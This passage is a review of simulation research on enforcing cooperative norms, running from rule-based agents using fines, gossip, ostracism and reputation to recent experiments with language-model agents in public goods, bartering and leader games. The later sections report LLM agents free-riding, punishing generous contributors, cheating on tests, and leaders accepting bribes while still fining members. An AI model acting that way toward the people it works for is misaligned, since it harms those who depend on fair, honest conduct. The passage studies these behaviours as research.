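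The size of the fine matters so much because a larger fine kills free-riders sooner, so punishers have fewer fines to impose. Suppose a group of ten has three free-riders and four punishers, and each punisher fines every free-rider at each step, losing 1 point per fine. With a fine of 5, a free-rider loses 20 points per step, earns about 2, and dies after three steps, by which time each punisher has lost 9 points. With a fine of 2, the free-rider survives for about nine steps and each punisher loses 27 points, more than half of what it started with. Punishment may have worked better in large groups because they contain more punishers who can fine the same free-rider.

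The same group also shows the difference between withholding and sitting out. If all seven others contribute, each earns 3 × 7/10 − 1 = 1.1 points. A gossiper that withholds instead earns 1.8 but looks like a free-rider to the others. The group then appears to contain four free-riders, which makes other agents more likely to stop contributing too. More gossip sets off more of these reactions, so gossip spreads the free-riding it was meant to stop. A gossiper that sits out doesn't set off these reactions.

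A gossiper that sits out, however, gives up 1.1 points, while each free-rider's income falls only from 2.1 to 2.0. Contributing loses points only when less than a third of the group contributes, so a gossiper that leaves when 20% of the group are free-riders often gives up a profit. Gossipers lose no points by passing on a name in this model, but they can lose as many by acting on it as they would by imposing a fine, and the free-rider loses far less than it would from the fine.

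Gossip also takes time to work. When gossipers sat out, 10 reports per step raised cooperation in the early steps, especially in groups of 5 and 10. But the 70% average is taken across different amounts of gossip, and cooperation was also fairly high when agents did not gossip and relied on their own memories. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from agents being able to leave a bad group.

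All types started in equal numbers, so free-riders made up a fifth of the agents in the punishment runs but only a seventh in the combined runs, which included all seven types. Some of the improvement in the combined runs may reflect this smaller share. The researchers did not vary the starting proportions, so the results don't show how many punishers or gossipers a population needs. They also measured contributions rather than earnings. Giardini and colleagues point out in their 2017 chapter that costly punishment can increase cooperation without increasing a group's average payoff.

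The chapter also describes a later version with more ways to use gossip. Gossipers could look for a better group, or a randomly chosen leader could pick the group's members. Gossipers that looked for a better group earned the highest scores in groups of 25. When punishers were also present, cooperation reached its maximum in large groups however gossipers used their information.

Choosing partners also seems to help reputation sustain cooperation in larger groups. According to the chapter, Suzuki and Akiyama (2005) found that visible reputations supported cooperation in groups of four but less often in larger ones. Vilone and colleagues (2016) let agents choose partners by reputation on a network, and everyone cooperated after ten generations, even in groups of 20. A follow-up study got the same result with private gossip that sometimes contained errors.

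### Shutting cheaters out

Agents that withhold contributions to enforce a norm also break it. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, see the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one refusal to cooperate can lead to an endless series of others. They propose ostracism instead, in which agents gradually cut a cheater off from everyone else.

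Their agents form a fixed network. To deal with an agent that isn't a neighbour, an agent must find a path to it through others, and every agent on the way can refuse to help. An enforcer can do four things:

- Avoiding: it refuses to deal with an agent it knows to be a cheater.
- Blocking: it refuses to put a known cheater in touch with its neighbours.
- Protecting: it leaves known cheaters out when it suggests partners to others.
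- Informing: after being cheated, it shows the record to the agents on the path.

If all agents avoid known cheaters, each pair of agents can have at most one violation. With n agents, the maximum is n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for 100 agents. The same slow learning held back followers with private memories on the food grid. Adding only blocking, only protecting or only informing doesn't lower the maximum, because a clever cheater can choose its victims in an order that makes the added measure ineffective.

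When every agent does all four, the maximum falls to the number of links in the network, which would be 500 if each of the 100 agents had ten neighbours. After each violation, the victim informs everyone on the path, including the neighbour through whom the cheater set out. That neighbour then blocks the cheater, who loses one way into the network.

The design also deals with false accusations. Agents send their dealings along the path as encrypted messages, and a victim informs the others by revealing a message's contents. The agents on the path can then encrypt the revealed text and check that it matches the message they passed on. This works for digital records such as shared files, where anyone can see whether a file broke a size limit, but not for most gossip between people.

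These maximums assume that everyone enforces the norm. In simulations where only some agents did, violations were fewer when enforcement was stricter and more agents took part. In the earlier simulations in Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer's *Distributed Norm Enforcement Via Ostracism*, agents could not always exclude a cheater completely, but violations still fell substantially. The researchers left open why an agent would bother to block cheaters or inform others, so they did not test whether ostracism suffers from second-order free riding.

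### Penalties that follow the amount of cheating

Another way to reduce the burden of punishment is to impose no more of it than necessary. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, let agents in a prisoner's dilemma adjust their penalties after each step:

- If the number of defectors has not fallen and is above a tolerated level, the penalty rises by 0.1 points.
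- If the number has fallen or is below that level, the penalty drops by 0.1 points.

The tolerated level keeps penalties from rising forever when agents defect only occasionally to try it out. The researchers compared plain punishment with sanctions, which also invoke the norm. In the sanction runs, agents that had not yet recognised the norm still used plain punishment, and the table counts both punishments and sanctions.

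| Enforcement | Penalties per step | Average penalty | Points taken per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, fixed | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Punishment, adjustable | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Sanctions, fixed | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Sanctions, adjustable | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

Adjusting the penalty reduced the points taken by 55% under punishment and 46% under sanctions. (Villatoro and colleagues give 66% and 56%, which don't match their own table. They also write that fixed sanctions saved 32% compared with fixed punishment, but 7.9 is 32% of 24.4, so the saving was 68%.)

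Under punishment, the adjustable penalty was no smaller on average, because agents repeatedly lowered it when defection fell and then had to raise it once defecting became profitable again. Under sanctions, agents kept cooperating for a while after the penalty fell because they had come to regard the norm as important.

This also helped when newcomers arrived. After 5,000 steps, the researchers added free-riders to a population that had begun with 100 agents. With sanctions, cooperation stayed high even after 200 free-riders had joined, whereas with punishment, 100 were enough to destroy it.

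The simulation provides little evidence about who would volunteer to punish. Agents lost points by penalising others, but the program did not count this loss when it updated their readiness to punish. The totals in the table also exclude the loss, since they equal the number of penalties multiplied by the penalty size.

Like Andrighetto and Villatoro, the researchers assumed from the start that sanctions influence agents more than punishment does. In *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, Villatoro Segura (2011) tested that assumption on people. Groups of four played a public goods game for 30 rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player. In 12 of the groups, they could also attach a free message saying how much the other person should contribute and why.

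People in these groups contributed more and used fewer penalties. They sent about half of their penalties without a message and 43% with the explanation that everyone would be better off. The other two available reasons, that people were supposed to contribute and that contributing would avoid punishment, accounted for only about 7%. The experiment supports the idea that explaining a penalty makes it more effective, but when people gave a reason, they mostly appealed to the common benefit rather than to a norm.

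### Alliances against cheaters

Punishers can also reduce their individual losses by acting together. Patrzyk and Takáč (2017), in *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, simulated agents of unequal strength that play a prisoner's dilemma and may then fight. At first, only the two players could fight. In small populations, the most successful agents attacked their partner whatever it had done, because winning fights made others afraid of them. Agents that attacked only defectors had fewer chances to build such a reputation.

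In a second model, eight observers watched each pair and could join in. "Rangers" fought on the side of cooperators and "thugs" on the side of defectors. If m agents attack together, each loses

6 / m²

points. A lone attacker loses 6 points, two lose 1.5 each and three lose about 0.7 each. An alliance therefore reduces the total loss as well as dividing it, from 6 points to 3 and then to 2. The winners also gain a reputation for toughness, which benefits weak agents that would rarely win alone.

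Rangers succeeded only if they could defect against agents they had seen defecting. When they had to cooperate with everyone, thugs exploited them and took over. With the more flexible rules, rangers took over in 65% of 120 runs with populations of 50 or 100. In one such run with 100 agents, both players cooperated in 86% of games.

With 500 agents, thugs won under every rule, and in one run both players defected in almost 98% of games. Each agent could remember only 50 others, which was everyone in the smallest population but a tenth of the largest. Patrzyk and Takáč explain that rangers therefore cooperated with defectors they didn't recognise.

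Alliances thus reduce the punisher's losses without ensuring that punishment serves a useful norm. Thugs benefited from the same reduction as rangers, and whichever group became dominant stayed dominant. Patrzyk and Takáč could not identify what decided the outcome in small populations. Their agents met partners at random from the whole population, and they suggest that local interaction might help rangers in larger populations.

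### A good name for punishers

Punishers can also benefit directly from their reputation if others help only agents that punish. Earlier studies of reputation had found that refusing to help people with a bad reputation usually works better than punishing them. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which punishment can still make the population better off.

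In each round, a donor can give up c points to help a partner, who gains b. Some agents always help and some never do. The rest, called reciprocators here, follow three rules:

1. If someone helped them in the previous round, they help their next partner, whoever it is.
2. If nobody did, they help a partner with a good reputation.
3. If nobody did and the partner has a bad reputation, they pay γ points to take β points from it.

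An agent keeps a good reputation only by doing exactly what a reciprocator would do. When there are defectors, agents that help everyone and never punish therefore get a bad reputation, as defectors do. This makes second-order free riding an offence without a separate metanorm.

If a share z of the population are reciprocators and the rest are defectors, their average payoffs per round are:

- reciprocator: bz − c(2z − z²) − γ(1 − z)²
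- defector: bz² − βz(1 − z)

Reciprocators always help each other, but they help a defector only if they themselves received help in the previous round, so a defector's benefit contains z² instead of z.

The two types can coexist where these payoffs are equal. The table gives the results for b = 3 and c = 1. The second line shows the effect of a weak fine, and the third uses values from one of Sasaki and Uchida's examples.

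| Fine (β) | Punisher pays (γ) | Reciprocators needed at the start | Reciprocators in the long run | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any share above 0 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More than 33% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | More than 18% | 70% | 1.13 |

The weak fine lowers everyone's payoff without increasing the number of reciprocators. The stronger fine raises the average payoff by half, but the average remains well below the 2 points everyone would earn if all agents helped. With either fine, reciprocators disappear if their starting share of the population is too small, because having so many defectors to punish puts them at a disadvantage.

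In the last case, a reciprocator's good reputation brings it about 0.64 points of extra help per round and saves it 0.32 points in fines. It gives up 0.91 points by helping and only 0.05 by punishing, so its gains and losses are about equal. An agent that did everything else right but never punished would save those 0.05 points and lose benefits worth about 0.95.

The permanent minority of defectors is useful in this model because it keeps exposing agents that don't punish. Without defectors, there would be nobody to punish, and agents that help everyone would keep their good reputations. Such agents could then become common by chance and leave the population open to defectors, much as vengefulness drifts away in Axelrod's game when nobody cheats.

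It also helps reciprocators survive when following their more complicated strategy reduces their payoff. In the last case, they can survive a loss of up to about 0.27 points per round. Without the first rule, agents that always help can displace them even when the loss is tiny.

Sasaki and Uchida assume an unlimited population in which anyone can meet anyone, everybody agrees on each agent's reputation, and nobody makes mistakes. They also fix the rule agents use to judge each other, whereas Xu and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed when agents could choose from a wide range of rules. It is less certain that people would give punishers a good name. Patrzyk and Takáč cite experiments in which observers liked people more for punishing on someone else's behalf, but also a study that casts doubt on this.

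## Populations of language-model agents

In all the simulations described so far, researchers either wrote the agents' strategies or defined the set of strategies that could arise through selection or learning. More recently, researchers have built populations from large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt, the model writes an answer, and a program extracts a move from it. The agents are usually copies of the same model, and none is explicitly programmed to cheat, obey or punish.

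Payoffs also work differently for language models. An agent on the food grid dies when its strength reaches zero, and a low scorer in Axelrod's game leaves no offspring. A language model only receives a line of text with its new score, so punishing it with a fine has no effect unless it takes that line into account in its next answer.

Studies of language-model agents also test whether cheaters earn more than followers, whether punishment increases cooperation, and whether it helps to know who the cheaters are.

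### Early experiments

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's game to see whether seven copies of GPT-4 would develop metanorms by themselves. The prompt gave each agent a boldness level and a vengefulness level, each out of 7. An agent could take a test honestly for about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. All the agents then saw who had cheated and spoke in turn. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 away from another agent.

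Groups with high values for both traits punished most, but their ten runs varied widely. In two runs nobody punished anyone. In two others almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished a cheater, because they saw this as disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm. It is the reverse of Axelrod's because it protected cheating, but it fits Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can uphold any rule. It also makes some sense under these payoffs, since cheating doesn't reduce the other agents' points. A group that always cheated and never punished would average 80 points per agent, compared with 50 for an honest group.

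Vallinder and Hughes added selection in an experiment summarised by Anagnou and Salge (2026) in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Twelve copies of one model decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another, each following its own one-sentence strategy. The higher-scoring half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' advice before writing their strategies. Over ten generations, giving rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined among copies of GPT-4o, and often collapsed among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while the Gemini agents punished so much that they ended up with less. The same rules led to opposite results with different models, and this has happened repeatedly since.

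### Giving less and earning more

Without punishment, free riders in a public goods game always earn more than the contributors in their group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove the same for a game in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p. When two players at the same table have contributed x and y in total, the first player's expected lead is

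y − x if the table reaches the target, and (1 − p)(y − x) if it doesn't.

Unless the loss is certain, a player that contributed less comes out ahead of one that contributed more, whether the group succeeds or fails. When two models played in the same group, Grok 4.20, which contributed the most, earned the least of the five models in the study.

Low contributors don't necessarily take over. The researchers put the measured payoffs into a mathematical model in which agents copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At p = 0.9, the language models that copying favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for language models chosen at random.

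When 30 agents mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at p = 0.5 and 0.9. This model almost always contributed exactly a sixth of the target. In the larger population, a low contributor still outscores the others at its table, but it often makes the table fail, and agents at successful tables then earn more than it does. Axelrod's twenty agents are like the single table, because each agent's cheating harms all of its competitors.

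### Sanctions that agents could avoid

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven copies of a model choose between two public goods games in each of 15 rounds. In both games, each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the program multiplied the game's pool by 1.6 before dividing it among the members. Only one of the games let members spend tokens to reward another member, by adding 1 token to that member's payoff, or to punish them, by removing 3. An agent ended a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and with 52 if everybody contributed everything.

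The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last five rows of the table show the reasoning models. The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose the game with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
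| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned at greater length, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference. The copies of o1-mini chose the game without sanctions 72% of the time, so well over half of their free riding took place where nobody could punish it.

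In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that served as the template, human participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded. The ordinary models mostly rewarded. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, an average contribution of c tokens gives an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c tokens. GPT-4o earned almost exactly this amount. By the same formula, o3-mini at high effort would have earned 47.5 tokens without punishment. It earned 37.0, so punishment destroyed about 10.5 tokens per agent per round. These agents would have earned more, 40 tokens each, if nobody had contributed or punished.

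The researchers didn't run the game with the sanctions removed, so the results can't show how much the threat of punishment added to contributions.

### Punishment that fell on contributors

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), four copies of a model from the Qwen 2.5 family played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In one version, players could then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. In a well-known experiment with human players under these rules, the option to punish raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

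Among the language models, the penalty lowered final contributions at all six sizes tested, by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens. Teo called the penalty a "deduction" in that comparison, and also tried three other words for it at four of the sizes. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the other figures are average contributions in the last round.

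| Model size | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Contributions were higher with punishment in only one of the sixteen combinations. The size of the drop depended heavily on the word, ranging from 1.8 to 6.6 tokens for the 14-billion-parameter model.

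The models often punished the wrong agents. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, an agent received about half a unit more punishment for each extra token it contributed. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. The agents punished about as much after being fined as they did otherwise, whereas people who punish generous players are often taking revenge for an earlier fine. At two of the three sizes, the pattern was strongest in the first round, before any agent had a reason for revenge. Teo thinks the agents picked out the most conspicuous contributor, but treats the finding as tentative because it changed with the wording of the prompt.

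Badly aimed fines may not fully explain why contributions fell, because the largest model aimed better and its contributions didn't rise either. The program also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

### Who pays for enforcement

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents that followed fixed rules and fished in one lake, where the stock grew back more slowly once they had overfished it. Agents could inspect a neighbour and give up some of their own payoff to punish it for taking more than an agreed limit. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the stock collapsed sooner. Heavier penalties generally helped the group survive longer if fish grew back at a moderate rate.

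The researchers then replaced the rule-based agents with language models. These agents could also punish, but the researchers never varied or removed the penalty. They varied whether agents could learn about more successful peers and whether they could vote on a common rule. Groups survived 16 rounds on average with neither, 18 with learning alone and 27 with voting alone. A shared rule therefore seems to help, but how much of that benefit depends on punishment is unknown. In the lake where fish grew back fastest, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived longest, so reasoning models are not always bad at cooperating.

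Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested costly punishment in a market of 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit produced and gaining 3 points per unit consumed of the other two. Agents had to barter, and could cheat by accepting a trade and then withholding their own goods. The prompt described every agent as self-interested. Programmed cheaters joined after round 50 and numbered 16 by round 151. The table gives average points per honest agent.

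| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheaters | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheaters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Public reputation, and agents can cut links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
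| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Costly punishment, in which an agent gave up 1 point to remove 3 from another, did worst. The low scores seem more likely to have come from agents punishing one another or trading less than from second-order free riding, which is Ng and Shen's explanation. Agents that left punishment to others should have scored about as much as agents with communication only, but the agents with costly punishment scored 41% less even before the first programmed cheater arrived. The regulator, which fined and suspended persistent cheaters without taking points from the other agents, did slightly better than communication alone. The mediator did best, without punishing anyone. If both parties handed a trade over to it, neither could cheat.

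Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the mediator condition with clumsier saboteurs in place of the programmed cheaters, the total was 14% higher. The gap between costly punishment and communication alone is much larger than that.

### Leaders who take bribes

A group can also give one member the job of punishing, so the others don't have to pay for it. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested this arrangement in 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, five agents received 10 points each and could contribute to a shared pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each agent. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, the members could offer the leader points, and the leader could accept them and still fine the members.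 Some games also included a programmed free rider that offered the leader 1 point per round.

The researchers told all the agents to maximise their own payoff. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings too, and told some of these leaders to put the group first when the two goals conflicted. The table gives the group's total earnings per round, which would be 50 if nobody contributed and no one was fined, and 125 on average if everybody contributed everything.

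| Model | Leader's priority | No payments possible | Payments possible | Programmed briber added | Programmed briber, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own payoff | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own payoff | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders that pursued only their own payoff fined free riders an average of 7.7 points when the free riders offered no bribe and 1.8 when they offered one. At a return of 0.5, an agent gains 5 points by keeping its 10 instead of contributing them. If leaders never fine full contributors, a free rider that offers no bribe would end up 2.7 points worse off than if it had contributed, while one that pays a 1-point bribe would end up 2.2 points better off. Leaders instructed to put the group first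 fined less overall but also reduced the fine for free riders that paid, from 2.3 points to 0.7.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered bribes. Their groups instead lost money because leaders fined too heavily for the cooperation they got in return. The study included no games without punishment, so these groups might have cooperated just as much without a leader.

### What agents did with information

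On the food grid, followers nearly caught up with cheaters once they shared the cheaters' names. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested gossip among copies of GPT-4o by repeating an experiment first run with people. Groups of four played a public goods game for six rounds, with new partners each round. In one version, agents could send a note about a player to that player's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone from the next round.

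People contribute more with gossip than without it, and most when they can also exclude each other. Among language-model agents given personalities and prompted to think about what kind of person they were dealing with, gossip raised contributions but exclusion did not raise them further. When the agents were also asked, before each decision, what strategy would maximise their long-term earnings, their contributions followed the human pattern. When they were instead asked how they felt, gossip still raised contributions, but adding exclusion lowered them.

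Cross and colleagues also tested whether punishers gain a good reputation, as Sasaki and Uchida's model requires. An onlooker could pay $2 to take $6 from a selfish player, and a new partner then decided how much money to entrust to the onlooker. Partners entrusted 50% of their money to onlookers that had punished and 41% to those that hadn't. People in the original experiment entrusted 62% and 45%, respectively. Onlookers punished 65% of the time when the partner would find out and 49% when it would not. Partners entrusted the same amount to punishers and non-punishers when the agents weren't prompted to consider what the other agent was like.

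In the market, public reputation scores did no better than communication alone. The agents in every condition already remembered how their partners had behaved and could broadcast warnings, so a score could add little. Reputation combined with the power to cut trade links did better. Ng and Shen took the idea from Fu and colleagues, whose agents raised cooperation in a public goods game from 0.19 to 0.85 when they could break off contact with defectors.

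Disclosing past behavior lowered earnings in some of the games with leaders. In half of the games, Baltaji and Varshney showed everyone all past contributions, offers, acceptances and fines. Where agents couldn't make payments, disclosure changed average earnings by between −2% and +7%. With a programmed briber in the group, it lowered earnings by 4% to 15% in all six combinations of model and instruction, and only one of these drops could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna members offered leaders 9 to 16 times as much when they could see the briber going unpunished.

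The result probably differs from the food grid's because agents had different ways to respond to what they learned. In the food grid, a follower that learned a cheater's name could rob it, but here a member that learned about the briber could not punish it or leave the group. It could only contribute less or offer a bribe of its own.

Baltaji and Varshney cite two other 2026 studies that combined reputation with language models and reached conflicting results. Ye and Steinhardt found that norm enforcement with reputations withstood exploitation, but Horibe and colleagues found that their agents failed to develop norms that could resist free riders.

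### Language models as judges

Reputation also depends on how agents judge what they hear. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helped or refused to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Almost all the models approved of helping someone in good standing and disapproved of refusing to.

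The models disagreed about how to treat people in bad standing. Most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged refusing to help. Their judgements therefore fall somewhere between image scoring, which condemns every refusal, and simple standing, which excuses refusing a person in bad standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns helping such a person.

The researchers then used these judgements in a mathematical model of 100 agents that copy successful strategies. When agents share the same opinions, they cooperate about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning, where any dealings with a bad person count as bad. When each agent forms its own opinions, the judgements of Llama 3.3 70B bring cooperation close to zero, while those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are near image scoring,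 keep it moderate. When the researchers asked several language models to judge so as to maximise cooperation, the models' judgements moved towards image scoring, which is far from the best rule when opinions are shared.

The language models served only as judges, not players, so the percentages show what would happen if simple agents relied on their judgments. A community that used several different language models could do worse than these figures suggest, because cooperation collapsed in Xu and colleagues' model when agents could choose among very different judging rules.

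### Who supplies the motive

Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments like these can't show which norms language models would form by themselves. They count a regularity as a norm only if the members of a group maintain it by affecting something the others have a stake in, and if another group in similar conditions could settle on a different one. In most experiments, the researcher supplies the stake. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, but they explained the payoffs and named the public goods game, which probably appears in the models' training text. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the results follow largely from the payoffs. By contrast, an agent that buys supplies for a company might be instructed to get a good deal but also tend, because of its training, to help the seller, with no score for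 either.

This objection limits what researchers can infer from the experiments about language models outside the laboratory. It matters less for the question of whether a given penalty restrains agents that seek points, which the older simulations also examined.

However, the payoffs explain less than Anagnou and Salge suggest. In the first of the public goods studies above, average contributions ranged from 5 to 19 tokens under identical payoffs. Huynh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they included games with no risk of loss, in which contributing only reduces an agent's payoff. In their original prompt, they referred to a "disaster" and told the group that it "must" reach the target. They then tried neutral wording, first alone and then with a statement that only the agent's own payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution out of 40 when there was no risk.

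| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Four of the five models wasted money until they were given a goal, and one continued to do so even then. With a 10% risk of loss, a player would keep an average of 36 units if nobody contributed, compared with 20 if everyone contributed a fair share. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units when the prompt included the selfish goal. When asked separately under the original prompt, both usually identified the choice with the higher average payoff.

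Telling an agent its payoff therefore doesn't always make it try to increase that payoff. This could explain why punishment did so little in Teo's games, where the neutral prompt never told the agents to try to earn tokens. It can't explain the poor result of costly punishment in the market, where the prompt made each agent's own total its only goal. GPT-5.6 Luna also seemed to respond to fines when told to maximise its payoff. In games with a programmed briber and disclosure, members that had offered a bribe and were fined anyway contributed about 5 points more in the next round, although agents that start near zero have little room to contribute less.

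### Wording and recall

Small changes to a prompt can affect results as much as the mechanism being tested. In the games with leaders and no payments, Claude Haiku 5.5 groups earned 21% less when the leader was told to put the group first than when it had only its own payoff to consider. The possibility of bribes lowered their earnings by 4% to 12%. Results from one prompt are therefore weak evidence about a mechanism. The finding that punishment didn't help the Qwen models is somewhat stronger because it held under nearly all the wordings.

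The models may also be repeating what they have read about well-known games. Teo argues that the Qwen models recall a response that suits the type of game instead of working one out. The largest model contributed 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, in line with the theory of repeated games. Under the same theory, it should have contributed less when the prompt announced the final round, but it almost never did. Gupta and colleagues gave their language models no payoff table, partly to make this kind of recall less useful.

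The gossip and exclusion results could reflect recall, since GPT-4o's training data may have included accounts of the original experiments from 2014 and 2016. The agents reproduced the human pattern only after the researchers had added the right prompts, which counts against simple recall. But the researchers kept adjusting the agents until they behaved like people, so the match is also weaker as independent evidence. Recall fits the Qwen results even less well, because those agents showed neither of the best-known findings about public goods games, that contributions decline over time and that punishment raises them.

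To test directly whether a group maintains a norm, Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Teo's comparison comes close to this test. Contributions were slightly higher without punishment, so punishment does not explain why those agents kept contributing. Anagnou and Salge accept one published case as a norm. Pairs of agents from a population of 24 earned points for choosing the same name, and the population settled on different names in different runs. But this norm, like the rule about who rings back after a dropped call, requires no sacrifice.
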